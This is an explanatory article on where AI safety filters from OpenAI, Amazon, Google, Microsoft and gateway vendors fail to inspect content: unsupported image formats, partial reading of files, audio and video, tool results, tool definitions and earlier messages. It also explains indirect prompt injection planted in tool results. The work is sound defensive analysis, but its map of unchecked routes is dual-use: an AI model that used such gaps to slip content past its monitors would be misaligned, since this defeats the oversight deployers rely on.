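# Gaps in AI safety filtering across input formats and APIs

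## What checks stand between a request and a model?

AI safety filtering uses programs that run outside an AI model to inspect its inputs and outputs. Such a program is called a filter, or a guardrail by many vendors, and it scores, flags or blocks content. For example, the Amazon cloud filter described in AWS's *Concepts* looks for five categories of harm (hate, insults, sexual content, violence and misconduct), three kinds of attack on a model's instructions, and 31 types of personal data.

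The models take in more than typed text. In the v1beta reference for its Gemini models, Google counts input under five modalities, or kinds of content: text, image, audio, video and document. A filter that handles only one or two of them leaves the rest of a request unchecked, and the model answers anyway. Vendors revise their documentation often and date little of it, so the product details that follow are as of early December 2026 unless another date is given.

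### The path of a request

Suppose a shop that sells washing machines runs a support chat. A customer types "Is my machine still under warranty?" and attaches a photo of the serial-number plate and a PDF of the receipt. The shop is the deployer because it built the application on another company's model and configures the filters.

The application puts all this into one request. Every API has a message schema, which sets the roles, fields and content blocks that a request must use. A role identifies who produced a message (the customer is the "user"), and a content block is one piece of a message, labeled by type. Under the schema in OpenAI's *Create a model response*, the question becomes an `input_text` block, the photo an `input_image` block and the receipt an `input_file` block. The application then sends the request to an endpoint, an API address for a specific function such as chat,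 audio or batch processing.

OpenAI accepts a photo or PDF as raw data, a web address, or the ID of a file that the application uploaded earlier. The request contains the file itself only when the application sends raw data. In the other two cases, a filter that checks the request along the way must either fetch the file or leave it unchecked.

Many deployers put a gateway between the application and the model. A gateway routes requests to one or more providers, translates them from one provider's schema into another's, and sometimes runs its own filters. Translation can lose content. The *Provider & CLI Compatibility Matrix* for LLM-Rosetta, a format converter, lists a bug, fixed in version 0.2.5, that silently dropped images. An input filter, in either the gateway or the application's own code, checks the parts of the request it can read and returns a result. This result doesn't necessarily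 block the request. The AWS filter, for example, only returns scores, and the shop's own code has to act on them.

Now the model reads the request. It has no access to the shop's warranty records, so it answers with a tool call, a request that outside software do something. Here the call names a function, `check_warranty`, and passes along the serial number from the photo. The model does not run the function. Google's *Function calling with the Gemini API* assigns that job to the developer, and OpenAI's *Function calling* sets out the same loop in five steps:

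1. The application sends a request with a list of available tools.
2. The model returns a tool call.
3. The application runs the code.
4. The application sends a second request containing the tool's output, known as the tool result.
5. The model gives its final answer, or asks for more tool calls.

In step 4, the warranty record enters as new input in a second request, after the customer's message. A deployer who runs the input filter only on the customer's message never checks the record. With that setup, an agent that makes fifty tool calls takes in fifty unchecked results.

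The final answer passes through an output filter, if the shop has one, before reaching the customer's screen. The model also wrote the tool call in step 2, but an output filter that checks only the text meant for the customer misses it.

### One tool result in three schemas

Suppose the warranty lookup returns the sentence "Covered until 14 March 2027". The providers wrap it differently. In simplified form, OpenAI's Responses API expects this:

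```
{ "type": "function_call_output",
  "call_id": "call_1",
  "output": "Covered until 14 March 2027" }
```

Anthropic, according to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, expects a block inside a user message:

```
{ "role": "user",
  "content": [
    { "type": "tool_result",
      "tool_use_id": "call_1",
      "content": "Covered until 14 March 2027" } ] }
```

And Google's current API takes a typed step:

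```
{ "type": "function_result",
  "call_id": "call_1",
  "name": "check_warranty",
  "result": "Covered until 14 March 2027" }
```

The sentence appears under `output`, `content` or `result`, depending on the API, and only Anthropic's version has the role "user", although no user wrote it. OpenAI's older Chat Completions API uses a fourth format, a separate message with the role "tool". A filter that scans the user's messages could therefore check the warranty record on one API and skip it on another.

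OpenAI allows the result to contain text, images and files, and Anthropic allows text, images, documents and search results. A scanned warranty certificate in the result would sit one level deeper than the customer's own photo, so a filter that checks only the top level of a message would miss it.

### Three layers of protection

The innermost layer is the model's safety training, which teaches it to decline harmful requests. It is not a filter in the sense used here, because no separate program inspects the content. This training can affect how the model responds to anything it reads, including the photo, the receipt and the warranty record. However, the deployer gets no score from this layer and cannot direct it to check particular content.

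The provider's built-in filters sit around the model and run on the provider's servers, so they can in principle check the complete input, including stored files and earlier conversation. However, they are not always on. Google's safety settings assign a threshold to each harm category, and one of the permitted values switches the filter off. Images have four categories of their own. OpenAI's *Moderation* describes a different arrangement, in which the deployer adds a field to the request and receives scores for the input and the output while the model generates as usual. The scores cover tool-call arguments and tool outputs but not tool names and descriptions, which the model also reads because OpenAI inserts function definitions into the system message.

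The outermost layer is the filters added by a deployer or a gateway. These can check only what passes through them, which may be only part of a conversation. Google's *Interactions API*, the company's recommended interface since June 2026, stores each exchange by default, and a later request can refer to it by ID. If a customer follows up with "Does that include the pump?", the application may send only those five words and an ID. The model receives the whole conversation, but a gateway filter has only the five words and anything it kept from earlier requests that took the same route. OpenAI also offers stored conversations.

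Tools that run on the provider's side are harder for this layer to filter. With Anthropic's server tools, such as web search, Claude runs the tool internally and incorporates the results into its response, so the search results reach the model before any outside filter can check them. In exchange, the outer layer lets the shop write its own rules and stop a receipt from leaving its network.

### What a coverage gap is

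The coverage gap on a given route is the content that the model accepts but the filter does not inspect. For output, it is the content that the model produces but the filter does not inspect.

The AWS documentation page *ContentBlock* lists twelve types of block for messages to and from models on Bedrock, Amazon's service for running them. One is text, and two are mostly bookkeeping (a cache marker and a wrapper that marks content for a guardrail). The other nine are images, audio, video, documents, search results, cited text, model reasoning, tool calls and tool results. Bedrock's standalone filter, `InvokeGuardrailChecks`, accepts only text blocks, so it doesn't accept any of these nine types.

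That figure is an upper limit, because not every model on Bedrock accepts every type, and a deployer can copy the text of a tool result or a PDF into a text block before calling the filter. The nine also apply only to the standalone route. AWS lets deployers attach a guardrail to the model call itself instead, where it assesses the whole message by default.

Coverage, the share of content that a filter has inspected, depends on the unit used to measure it. In one of Google's sample responses, the input consists of 10 text tokens and 258 image tokens (tokens are the small units into which a model divides its input). A text-only filter would cover one of the two modalities in that input but less than 4 percent of the tokens.

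A coverage gap occurs when a filter never inspects the content. A classifier error occurs when the filter inspects the content but misclassifies it, such as by passing something harmful or flagging the washing-machine receipt as fraud. Better training data or a different threshold may fix a classifier error, but neither helps with a photo the filter never processed. If a filter inspects a share *c* of the harmful items and recognises a share *r* of those, it catches *c* × *r* of the total. For example, a filter that inspects 60 percent of the harmful items and recognises 95 percent of those catches 57 percent overall, but a vendor who tests it only on content it can read will report a 95 percent detection rate.

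The two failures are easy to confuse in a log because both can leave a request unflagged. OpenAI's moderation model checks images for only six of its thirteen categories. For the other seven, including hate and harassment, it returns a score of 0 when an application sends an image alone. That 0 means the model did not check the image for that category, unlike a near-zero score for violence, which means it checked and found nothing. OpenAI also returns a field listing which input types each score applies to, and an empty list is a more reliable sign than a 0 that a category was not checked. In OpenAI's own sample output for an image, harassment has an empty list but a score of about 0.001, so a developer who looked for exact zeros would wrongly conclude that the image had been checked for harassment.

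A filter may be unable to check something because the file type is unsupported, the file is too large or the connection failed. A system fails open if it lets the unchecked content through and fails closed if it blocks it. OpenAI leaves this choice to the developer's code. When a moderation step cannot finish, the response may contain an error in place of the scores. OpenAI's sample code stops with an exception at that point, so it fails closed. An application that treats a missing flag as "not flagged" fails open. If the shop's system failed closed on PDFs, it would turn away every customer who attaches a receipt.

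### How gaps open without anyone intending them

Models gain input types faster than filters do. On 26 September 2024, OpenAI introduced a filter that takes images as well as text (*Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*, 2024). The filter is based on GPT-4o, a model from the same year. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), dated 2 June, lists the same two input types, and according to the current documentation, the filter does not classify audio. Over the same period, OpenAI's models advanced from GPT-4o to GPT-6 Astra. Part of the lag probably arises because a classifier needs labelled examples of each kind of harm in each modality. Seven of the filter's categories lack image support, which suggests that vendors add it one category at a time.

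AWS's filter takes input as typed blocks so that the format can carry images or documents "in the future" without a redesign. Until then, a deployer can send the filter a message in nearly the same structure the model uses, but has to remember that the filter and the model accept different types of content.

Upgrading a model can open a gap in a system that previously had none. According to the legacy edition of Google's *Function calling with the Gemini API*, only Gemini 3 series models accept images and PDFs in tool results. A deployer using an earlier model could therefore check everything in a tool result by filtering its text. After a switch to Gemini 3, the same code still runs, but any image a tool returns reaches the model unfiltered.

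Different teams, and often different companies, maintain the parts. The warranty chat may depend on the shop, a gateway vendor, a filter vendor and a model provider, each with its own release schedule. Google opened its Interactions API as a public beta in December 2025 and has since made it generally available (Schmid, *Interactions API*). The older interface is now legacy, and new models and multimodal features launch on the new one. A gateway vendor whose filter looks for tool results in the old place, a `functionResponse` part in a user message, has to make it check the new `function_result` step too. If the gateway rejects structures it does not recognise, the shop's developers notice the problem within minutes, but if it forwards them, the chat keeps working and the tool results reach the model unchecked.

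## Which kinds of content and file types do the filters inspect?

The main commercial filters all inspect text, and by 2026 they inspect images as well. They differ in which image formats they accept, how much of each file they analyse and which harms they look for. Few accept documents, and video and live speech mostly go unchecked.

The table below compares five filters, including OpenAI's moderation model and Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails, both mentioned earlier. The image limits for Bedrock Guardrails come from AWS's *Block harmful images with content filters*. Model Armor screens prompts and responses for models on any company's cloud, according to Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview*. Microsoft applies a default guardrail to most models on Microsoft Foundry, its platform for running models. Oracle's *Add Image Moderation to OCI Generative AI Guardrails* describes a similar service on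 Oracle's cloud.

The image formats listed for Microsoft in the table come from *Exercise*, a May 2026 Microsoft training page on the Content Safety service. The Foundry guardrails use that service's classifiers, but Microsoft does not state whether the same file limits apply in Foundry.

| Filter | Documentation as of | Images | Documents | Audio and video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation model | December 2026 | Up to 20 MB; 6 of 13 harm categories | No | No |
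| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | July 2026 | PNG, JPEG; up to 4 MB each, 20 per request | Not listed | Not listed |
| Google Model Armor, called directly | October 2026 | JPEG, PNG, BMP; up to 4 MB, one per request, no text alongside | Text in PDF, CSV, TXT, Word, PowerPoint and Excel files | No |
| Microsoft Foundry guardrails | June 2026 | JPEG, PNG, GIF, BMP, TIFF, WebP; up to 4 MB | Not listed | Whisper excluded, other speech models unclear; video not listed |
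| Oracle guardrails, version 1.1.0 | December 2026 (undated page) | JPEG, PNG, WebP; up to 170 megapixels each, 5 per request | Not listed | Not listed |

"No" means the filter does not accept this kind of content. "Not listed" is a weaker claim, meaning that the vendor's list of accepted content does not include it.

Of the three parts of the shop's request, OpenAI's filter accepts the question and the photo together, but the shop would have to extract the text of the PDF receipt first. Model Armor can check all three, though the photo needs a request of its own. (Through some of Google's own integrations it covers less.)

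Splitting a message this way can lose context. A photo of a repair technician is harmless, and the sentence "I know where he parks" may be too, but together they look like a threat. Microsoft offers a combined check of image and text because analysing them together can preserve that context. The text in such a request is limited to 1,000 characters.

### OpenAI's thirteen categories

Image support can also stop partway through a filter's list of harms. OpenAI's moderation guide gives the input types for each category:

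| Category | What it covers | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| `violence` | Death, violence or physical injury | Text and images |
| `violence/graphic` | The same in graphic detail | Text and images |
| `self-harm` | Promoting or depicting self-harm | Text and images |
| `self-harm/intent` | A speaker's own self-harm, or plans for it | Text and images |
| `self-harm/instructions` | Encouragement or advice on self-harm | Text and images |
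| `sexual` | Content meant to arouse, or that promotes sexual services | Text and images |
| `sexual/minors` | Sexual content that includes someone under 18 | Text only |
| `harassment` | Harassing language toward any target | Text only |
| `harassment/threatening` | Harassment that includes violence or serious harm | Text only |
| `hate` | Hate based on race, religion, disability or another protected trait | Text only |
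| `hate/threatening` | The same with violence or serious harm | Text only |
| `illicit` | Advice on committing illicit acts | Text only |
| `illicit/violent` | The same with violence or getting a weapon | Text only |

Most of the image categories concern things a camera can record, such as an injury, while most of the text-only categories concern things people usually put into words. But images can also carry the second kind of content, because they often contain words and because a symbol can express hate without them.

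If a customer sends the shop only a screenshot of an abusive message, the model can read the message in the image. OpenAI's filter scores the image for violence, self-harm and sexual content, but not for harassment.

Adding a caption does not fix this. If the customer types "Please read this", the filter can score that text in all thirteen categories, but the harassment score covers only those three words, not the screenshot. A deployer who looks only at the overall flag could not tell that the harassment score excludes the screenshot.

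Other vendors' filters cover different categories. Amazon's image filter covers hate, including the symbols of hate groups, and insults, including offensive hand gestures. Amazon has no self-harm category for any kind of content. Microsoft grades both text and images for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Two filters that both support images can therefore return different results for the same picture even when neither makes an error.

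### Amazon's image formats

AWS publishes both the formats its models' API accepts and the formats its filter supports, so the gap between them can be worked out exactly. The API is Converse, which gives applications one way to send messages to many different models on Bedrock. AWS's *converse* lists four valid image formats:

```
Accepted by Converse:        A = {PNG, JPEG, GIF, WebP}
Supported by the filter:     F = {PNG, JPEG}
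Accepted but not supported:  A \ F = {GIF, WebP}
```

The backslash means set difference, so A \ F is everything in A that is not in F. This difference may be smaller for a given model, because some models on Bedrock accept fewer formats than Converse does, or no images at all.

AWS does not document what happens to a GIF or WebP image when a deployer attaches a guardrail to a Bedrock call. AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API* (November 2026 copy) says that the guardrail assesses the whole message by default, but it does not mention image formats. Bedrock might reject the request, convert the image or pass it to the model unchecked. Only passing it unchecked would open a coverage gap, and a deployer has to test to find out which happens.

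According to the documentation, a deployer can mark content for checking by putting it in a `guardContent` block. Once a message contains such a block, the guardrail skips everything outside it, except under some policies, such as word filters. AWS's *GuardrailConverseImageBlock* allows only PNG and JPEG images inside the block. A GIF sent with a marked question must therefore stay outside the block, where the image filter does not evaluate it.

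When developers call Amazon's filter separately from the model, the only images it accepts are still PNG and JPEG. AWS's *GuardrailImageBlock* sets this limit for `ApplyGuardrail`, while `InvokeGuardrailChecks` accepts only text. The limit also applies to gateways that rely on Amazon's filter. In August 2026, Bifrost's *AWS Bedrock Guardrails* described a gateway setting, on by default, that sends PNG and JPEG images to the guardrail. Bifrost does not explain there what it does with other formats.

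Other filters support different subsets of the four image formats that Converse accepts. Oracle's list omits only GIF. Model Armor's omits GIF and WebP, and its third format is BMP, which Converse doesn't accept. Microsoft's list includes all four.

Converse accepts up to 20 images per message, each no larger than 3.75 MB and 8,000 pixels a side. The filter's own size limits are at least as high, so they do not create a gap. But the filter has a default rate limit of 25 images per second, which deployers cannot change. Two customers who each send 20 images in the same second would exceed it.

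The gap is larger for documents. Converse accepts nine document formats, nine video formats and several kinds of audio, but a `guardContent` block can hold only text or an image. A deployer could screen documents with Model Armor, which works with models outside Google's cloud. Its listed formats include five of the nine document formats: PDF, CSV, TXT, DOCX and XLSX. The other four are HTML and Markdown, which an application can easily send as plain text, and the older Word and Excel formats, DOC and XLS, which it would have to convert.

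### Switches and regions

Amazon's filter checks text by default, but it checks images only if the deployer enables this. A guardrail configured for a text chat will therefore not automatically check photos if the deployer later adds image uploads.

Image filtering also depends on the AWS region where the guardrail runs. In four regions (Northern Virginia, Oregon, Frankfurt and Tokyo), the image filter is generally available and covers six categories: hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct and prompt attacks, which are attempts to override a model's instructions. In another eight, including Ohio, London, Ireland and Sydney, the filter is in preview and doesn't cover misconduct or prompt attacks.

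AWS's own sample code turns on image filtering for hate, insults, sexual content and violence but sets the other two categories to text only. A developer in Frankfurt who copies the sample therefore gets the narrower coverage of a preview region.

Other vendors also require deliberate steps. Oracle's customers must request version 1.1.0 of the guardrails and use a separate input field for multimodal content. Google's customers choose text, images or both when they set up Model Armor in the console, and image screening works only through the multi-region endpoints for the US and the EU.

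### Reading only part of a file

A filter that supports a format may still analyse only part of a file. Amazon's content filter evaluates only the first 100 words of text in an image. A full printed page has roughly 500 words, so the filter would evaluate about a fifth of a photographed page, while a vision model may well process all of it.

That limit is in the July 2026 copy of AWS's image page but not in a March 2026 copy that AWS published for its European cloud. AWS may have introduced the limit between the two dates or only documented an existing one. A deployer who read the earlier copy could reasonably have assumed that the filter evaluated the whole page.

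Microsoft's combined check for images and text has a comparable limit. It uses optical character recognition (OCR) to turn the words in a picture into text, but it recognises at most 1,000 characters per image and truncates the rest. That is roughly 170 English words, at about six characters per word including the space. Developers also have to turn on OCR in each request.

Microsoft's image service analyses only the first frame of a GIF, so it checks 2 percent of a 50-frame animation. If the model also uses only the first frame, the filter has covered everything the model takes in. But if a shop publishes the GIF in a product review, customers will see the 49 unchecked frames. Sightengine's *How do you process GIF images with multiple frames (animated GIFs)?* describes a moderation service that analyses the full sequence, except for some GIFs with a very large number of frames.

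Model Armor extracts the text of a document but does not screen images embedded in files. Many of the shop's receipts are scans, and a scan saved as a PDF is usually an embedded image, so it would not be screened. The same receipt sent as a JPEG would qualify for image screening. Model Armor also checks web addresses for malicious sites, but only the first 256 in a prompt or response. Few chat messages contain close to that many, but a long spreadsheet of links could.

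These limits reduce coverage within a single file, so counting supported formats won't reveal them. For example, a deployer might list JPEG as supported for Amazon, even though the filter would inspect a photo of a washing machine but not most of the text in a photographed contract.

### Whisper and the newer speech models

Whisper is an OpenAI model that converts speech into text. Microsoft offers it in Foundry without the usual guardrails. If the shop passes the transcript to a chat model in Foundry, that model's guardrail checks it as an ordinary prompt, but no Foundry guardrail checks a transcript that the shop only displays as live captions or stores.

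It is less clear whether the exclusion covers newer speech models, because Microsoft describes it in two ways. A June 2026 copy of the Foundry guardrails overview excludes "audio models such as Whisper", and the documentation for the older Foundry portal used the same broad wording a month earlier. But Microsoft's page about default safety policies, also from June, excludes only Whisper. That page also has a table of active filters for "audio models", with the same seven entries as the table for text models: hate, violence, sexual content, self-harm, prompt injection, protected text and protected code.

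An older page does not resolve the conflict. In July 2025, Microsoft put the broad notice at the top of its guide to audio models, above a section on GPT-4o models for live conversation. Read literally, the notice would also exempt those models.

The narrower reading seems more likely, since Microsoft would have little reason to publish filter thresholds for audio models if it filtered none of them. On that reading, the guardrails would cover the conversational models that Microsoft listed in May 2026, such as `gpt-realtime` and `gpt-realtime-1.5`. Microsoft's classifiers handle text and images, so any check on speech presumably runs on a transcript, although Microsoft does not confirm this.

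The least certain case is a model from the same month, which Microsoft's *gpt-realtime-whisper* describes as transcribing live audio for captions and voice assistants. It shares Whisper's name and function, but Microsoft doesn't say in the description whether filters apply to it. For text, Microsoft suggests that developers send a prompt that should trigger the filter and look for a `content_filter` code in the response. A deployer would learn more from a spoken version of that test than from the documentation.

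### Live speech and video

Older voice assistants converted speech to text, sent the text to a model and read the answer aloud, so a text filter could check everything that reached the model. In OpenAI's Realtime API, an interface for live conversation, the model takes in the audio directly. A separate speech-recognition model produces a transcript if the developer wants one, but OpenAI warns that the transcript may differ from the conversational model's interpretation of the audio and is only "a rough guide".

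Transcription runs in parallel with the model's response, so the transcript may arrive before or after the response begins. A filter that has to approve the transcript first must hold back the response until the transcript is ready.

LiteLLM's *Realtime API Guardrails* describes a gateway that checks speech by inspecting its transcript. The gateway forwards the customer's audio to OpenAI unchanged, waits for the transcript of each turn, and runs its guardrail on that text before the model responds. The check has to run on every turn because a voice session is one long connection rather than a series of separate requests. Since the guardrail inspects only the transcript, anything the speech-recognition model omits or transcribes incorrectly reaches the conversational model unchecked.

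Transcripts of the model's own speech can also be wrong. In a *Bug Report* on OpenAI's forum, a developer describes a voice session on Microsoft's cloud in which `gpt-realtime-2` spoke off-task nonsense while the transcript showed a normal answer about comparing plans. The developer reports this happening two or three times in about two weeks of testing. In such a case, an output filter running on the transcript would check words that the listener never heard. This is only one user's report, so we can't tell from it how common the fault is.

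Some vendors accept audio directly. Lakera's *Container version* (2026), the March release notes for a guardrail product, lists new logging for requests to an endpoint named `v2/guard/audio`. The notes do not specify formats, length limits or harm categories, or whether the endpoint analyses the sound or a transcript.

Support for recorded media is much broader. In July 2026, Tencent Cloud listed moderation for images, audio and video. Its audio check accepts ten formats and recordings of up to three hours. Its video check accepts files of up to 5 GB and 100,000 frames, which is a little over an hour at 25 frames per second.

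Moderation of recorded video is therefore an established service, but the formats it supports can differ from those a model accepts. Of the nine video formats that Converse accepts, Tencent's list includes only four: MP4, MKV, WMV and FLV. A deployer using both would have to convert or refuse files in the other five.

### Why the limits exist

Images and video differ largely in volume. One minute of video at 25 frames per second contains 1,500 images. At Amazon's default limit of 25 images per second, checking every frame would use an account's entire allowance for a full minute. Sightengine charges for more operations as the number of frames in a GIF rises, but never more than it would charge for submitting each frame separately.

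Sampling reduces the number of video frames a filter must check, but the filter can then miss anything that appears only briefly. At one frame per second, it checks 60 of the 1,500 frames in a one-minute clip recorded at 25 frames per second, or 4 percent. Microsoft's first-frame rule is the extreme case of this tradeoff.

A filter in front of a model delays every answer. A moderation service can take several minutes to check an uploaded video without anyone minding, but a customer on a voice call notices a pause of a second or two. This is probably why vendors support recorded media more fully than live speech. It may also explain the caps on text in images, since running OCR and then a text classifier on a dense page takes longer than classifying a photo.

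The classifiers also have input length limits, usually far below those of the models they protect. The vendor has to split, truncate or skip any prompt over the limit. Google Cloud publishes Model Armor's limits in tokens and has raised them several times.

Converting other kinds of content into text lets a vendor reuse a mature text filter, and most speech checks appear to work this way. The conversion discards information, though. A transcript records the words "nice house you have" but not the menacing tone, and it leaves out background sounds. A classifier that works on the audio itself could use both the tone and the background sounds, but the vendor would need labelled recordings, probably in many languages.

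### Changes since 2024

Image filtering has progressed the most. In July 2024, according to Microsoft's *QuickStart*, the company's image filter accepted pictures of up to 2,048 pixels a side. By May 2026 the limit was 7,200 pixels, which allows about twelve times the area. Microsoft's combined check for images and text entered preview on 24 September 2024 (Shao, 2024, *Multimodal Public Preview Blog*), two days before OpenAI released its own filter for both.

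Amazon followed on 4 December 2024 with a preview of image filtering, announced in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails supports multimodal toxicity detection for image content (Preview)* (2024). At that stage, the misconduct and prompt-attack categories covered only text. On 28 March 2025, AWS extended image support to all six categories, as announced in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces the general availability of industry-leading image content filters* (2025). AWS advertised there that its safeguards block "up to 88%" of harmful multimodal content, but didn't describe the test behind the figure or the file formats it included.

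The four regions that had general availability in March 2025 were still the only ones with it in July 2026. Deployers in the preview regions still have the four image categories from December 2024.

Google's filter began with text and expanded from there, as Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes* record:

- **February 2025:** Google Cloud introduces Model Armor.
- **May 2025:** All of its filters support up to 2,000 tokens.
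- **June 2025:** Model Armor begins screening text in Word, PowerPoint and Excel files.
- **July 2025:** The limit for prompt-injection detection rises to 10,000 tokens.
- **September 2025:** Google Cloud caps files and text at 4 MB and skips anything larger.
- **June 2026:** Image screening enters preview.
- **August 2026:** The limit for prompt injection and the main harm categories rises to 65,536 tokens, or about 262,000 characters.

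The text limit for those filters thus grew more than thirtyfold in fifteen months, and images arrived sixteen months after the launch.

Filter support for audio and video has changed much less. In October 2026, Google Cloud still excluded both from Model Armor's coverage. OpenAI listed both as "Not supported" for *omni-moderation* in May 2026.

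## Which parts of a message do the filters read?

The field that contains a piece of text can cause a filter to skip it, even if the filter is able to read it. In the shop's support chat, the warranty lookup returned the sentence "Covered until 14 March 2027". A guardrail attached to Amazon's Converse API checks that sentence if a customer types it but skips it if it arrives as a tool result.

A request has several fields besides the customer's latest message. The system prompt holds the deployer's standing instructions, such as "Answer only questions about our washing machines." Tool definitions give the name, description and parameters of each tool the model may call. Unless the provider stores the conversation, the application resends the earlier messages, tool calls and tool results with each request. Many models write reasoning before they answer, and some APIs return it in a separate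 block.

The table below compares what products check by default. The OpenAI column describes inline moderation, which lets a developer request moderation scores along with a model's response. Microsoft has two columns because its coverage differs between models and agents. The last two columns describe gateways and are based on Portkey's *Supported Endpoints & Capabilities* and agentgateway's *About guardrails*.

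| Field | Amazon Converse | OpenAI inline moderation | Microsoft Foundry models | Microsoft Foundry agents | Portkey | agentgateway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation as of | November 2026 | August 2026 | May–June 2026 | June 2026 | July 2026 | December 2026 |
| System prompt | Conflicting statements | Not stated | Tagged documents only | Not stated | Conflicting statements | Yes |
| Latest user message | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
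| Earlier messages | Yes, unless the deployer marks other text | Not stated | No | Not stated | No | Yes |
| Tool definitions | No | No | Not stated | Not stated | Yes, if in the system prompt | Not stated |
| Tool-call arguments | No | Yes, if in the conversation | No | Optional, in preview | Yes | Only if configured |
| Tool results | No | Yes, if in the conversation | No | Optional, in preview | Yes, as the last message | Yes |
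| Model reasoning | No | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Yes, in responses, if unencrypted |

The latest user message is the only field that all six columns cover.

### Tool results

Tool results matter most for agents because they often contain text written by outsiders. The warranty record comes from the shop's own database, but an agent that searches the web or opens email reads text that anyone could have written. An attacker can plant instructions there, hoping the model will follow them. This is called indirect prompt injection, and Microsoft (2025) lists it among the most widely used techniques in the AI vulnerability reports it receives. One common result is that the attacker obtains the user's private data.

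A filter on the customer's messages won't catch this attack, because the customer didn't write the instructions. Amazon's guardrails include a detector for prompt attacks, but when an application uses tools, none of the filters in a Converse guardrail, including that detector, check tool results, tool definitions or tool-call arguments. Planted text could still trigger the guardrail later if the model repeated it in an answer, but by then the model would already have processed it.

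The classifier can check this text. When a deployer connects the same Amazon guardrail through agentgateway, the gateway sends the text of tool results to the guardrail by default. This default seems recent. In September 2026, agentgateway's default list included only the system prompt and regular message text, and deployers had to add tool content themselves. By December, the list also included tool results.

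Portkey's input filters check only the last message in a request. A tool result is usually the last message when the application sends it back, so the filters check it. But a model can call several tools at once, and OpenAI's Chat Completions format puts each result in its own message. If Portkey's rule applies literally, the filters would check only the last of these results. Portkey doesn't address this case, so a deployer whose agent makes parallel calls should test it.

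### Tool-call arguments and definitions

Tool-call arguments carry data from the model to outside software. For example, a model might put a customer's home address into a web search. AWS's *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK*, a blog post available in August 2026, warns that without an added check, nothing validates these arguments before the tool runs.

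To stop a tool call, a filter has to check the arguments before the tool runs. OpenAI covers arguments "when they appear in conversation content", but does not specify when it checks them. The arguments appear first in the model's output and again when the application sends the conversation back with the tool's result. Only a score on the output can arrive in time, because the tool has already run by the second request. OpenAI scores both input and output, so it probably covers the arguments at both points, but it does not confirm this.

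With agentgateway, deployers can add arguments through a setting called `scope`, but any value they enter replaces the default:

```
No scope set:                   system prompt, messages, tool results
scope: [ToolInput]              tool-call arguments only
scope: [SystemPrompt, Messages,
        ToolOutput, ToolInput]  all four
```

A deployer who writes only `ToolInput`, intending to check tool arguments as well, turns off the other three checks on requests. For streamed responses, agentgateway can check only message text, so it cannot check tool arguments before the tool runs.

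There is also a practical reason not to filter tool-call arguments. Some filters mask personal data by replacing it with a placeholder. These arguments are usually in JSON, a structured format, and according to agentgateway, masking can corrupt the JSON so that the provider can no longer parse it.

Few filters check tool definitions. OpenAI's inline moderation skips them and the schemas that set the format of the model's answer. Skipping tool definitions matters little when the deployer writes them, but many agents now load tools from other companies through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI systems to tools and data. The model then reads descriptions written by those companies.

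API7, another gateway vendor, scans the arguments and results of MCP tool calls but not the `tools/list` exchange. It describes this exchange as carrying "no tool content", although agents get tool descriptions through it. By contrast, a Microsoft toolkit that agentgateway (2026) described in June defines eight checkpoints in an agent's run, and the one before each model call inspects tool definitions along with the messages.

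### Checkpoints around tools

A guardrail in Microsoft Foundry can check content at four points: user input, tool call, tool response and output. In June 2026, the two tool checkpoints were in preview and worked only for agents built in Microsoft's Foundry Agent Service. Developers who called a Foundry model directly and ran the tools in their own code could not use these two checkpoints.

At the tool-call checkpoint, the guardrail scans the content the agent is about to send. If it finds a problem, the call does not run and the agent stops until the user sends another message. At the tool-response checkpoint, the guardrail scans everything the tool sends back before the agent adds it to memory.

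The tool also has to support these checks. Microsoft listed eight tools that do in an April 2026 copy of its documentation. Four look up information: Bing Custom Search, Bing grounding, SharePoint grounding and Azure AI Search. The other four are Browser Automation, OpenAPI, Azure Functions and the Fabric Data Agent.

The controls have no effect on any other tool, including MCP servers, even if the deployer has configured them. The shop could cover its warranty lookup by offering it to the agent through Azure Functions or OpenAPI. If the agent has its own guardrail, the shop would also have to put the controls there, because that guardrail overrides the model's.

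Microsoft's guided setup turns on validation of tool responses if the deployer says that the agent calls external tools. Microsoft says that the setup also turns on spotlighting, a technique that re-encodes documents so that the model treats them as less trustworthy. But in June 2026, Microsoft listed spotlighting as unsupported for agents, so it may be inactive even if the deployer accepts the recommended settings.

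Developers who call a Foundry model directly can also put retrieved text, such as a web page or an email, between document tags, which lets the guardrail scan it for indirect attacks. Microsoft recommends escaping special characters in the text so that the safety system can parse it. The guardrail does not run this check on untagged documents, so coverage depends on the developer's code tagging every piece of outside text.

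AWS shows developers how to build comparable checks themselves. Its August 2026 post includes sample code for Strands, a toolkit for building agents, that calls the guardrail at three points: when the user's message arrives, before each tool call and after each tool call. The sample has gaps of its own:

- **Arguments:** It checks an argument only if its value is plain text. If a tool takes a list or a nested structure, the sample skips the text inside.
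- **Results:** It checks text blocks but not images. It also applies the guardrail's output policies to them, so a developer should confirm that those policies cover prompt attacks.

A gateway can run such checks without any change to the agent's code. AWS announced this feature for its own agent gateway on 17 June 2026, covering both the inputs and outputs of tool calls (*Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy*). The deployer still has to choose which field the policy checks. In *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies*, Jinno (2026) tested a policy that checked `context.input.prompt`. The gateway blocked a violent threat in that field, but Jinno notes that an agent whose requests use a `messages` field needs a policy with a different path.

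### Earlier messages and system prompts

When developers call a model through Chat Completions, Microsoft by default checks the latest user message for harm and, optionally, for prompt attacks. Portkey checks the last message, whoever wrote it. Under either rule, if every turn of a chat passes through the same filter, the filter checks each user message once, when it is new.

The rules fail when the filter did not handle the earlier turns, for example because the shop imported a conversation from another service. They can also miss harm spread over several messages. For example, a customer might ask where a technician parks and, two messages later, describe a plan to hurt him.

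In Chat Completions, a tool result has the role "tool", so it can be the last message but never the latest user message. Portkey's rule therefore covers a tool result when it is the last message, but Microsoft's rule does not.

System prompts normally come first, so Portkey's last-message rule should skip them. But Portkey also says that its input filters evaluate function definitions in the system prompt. That would require an exception to the last-message rule, and Portkey does not describe one.

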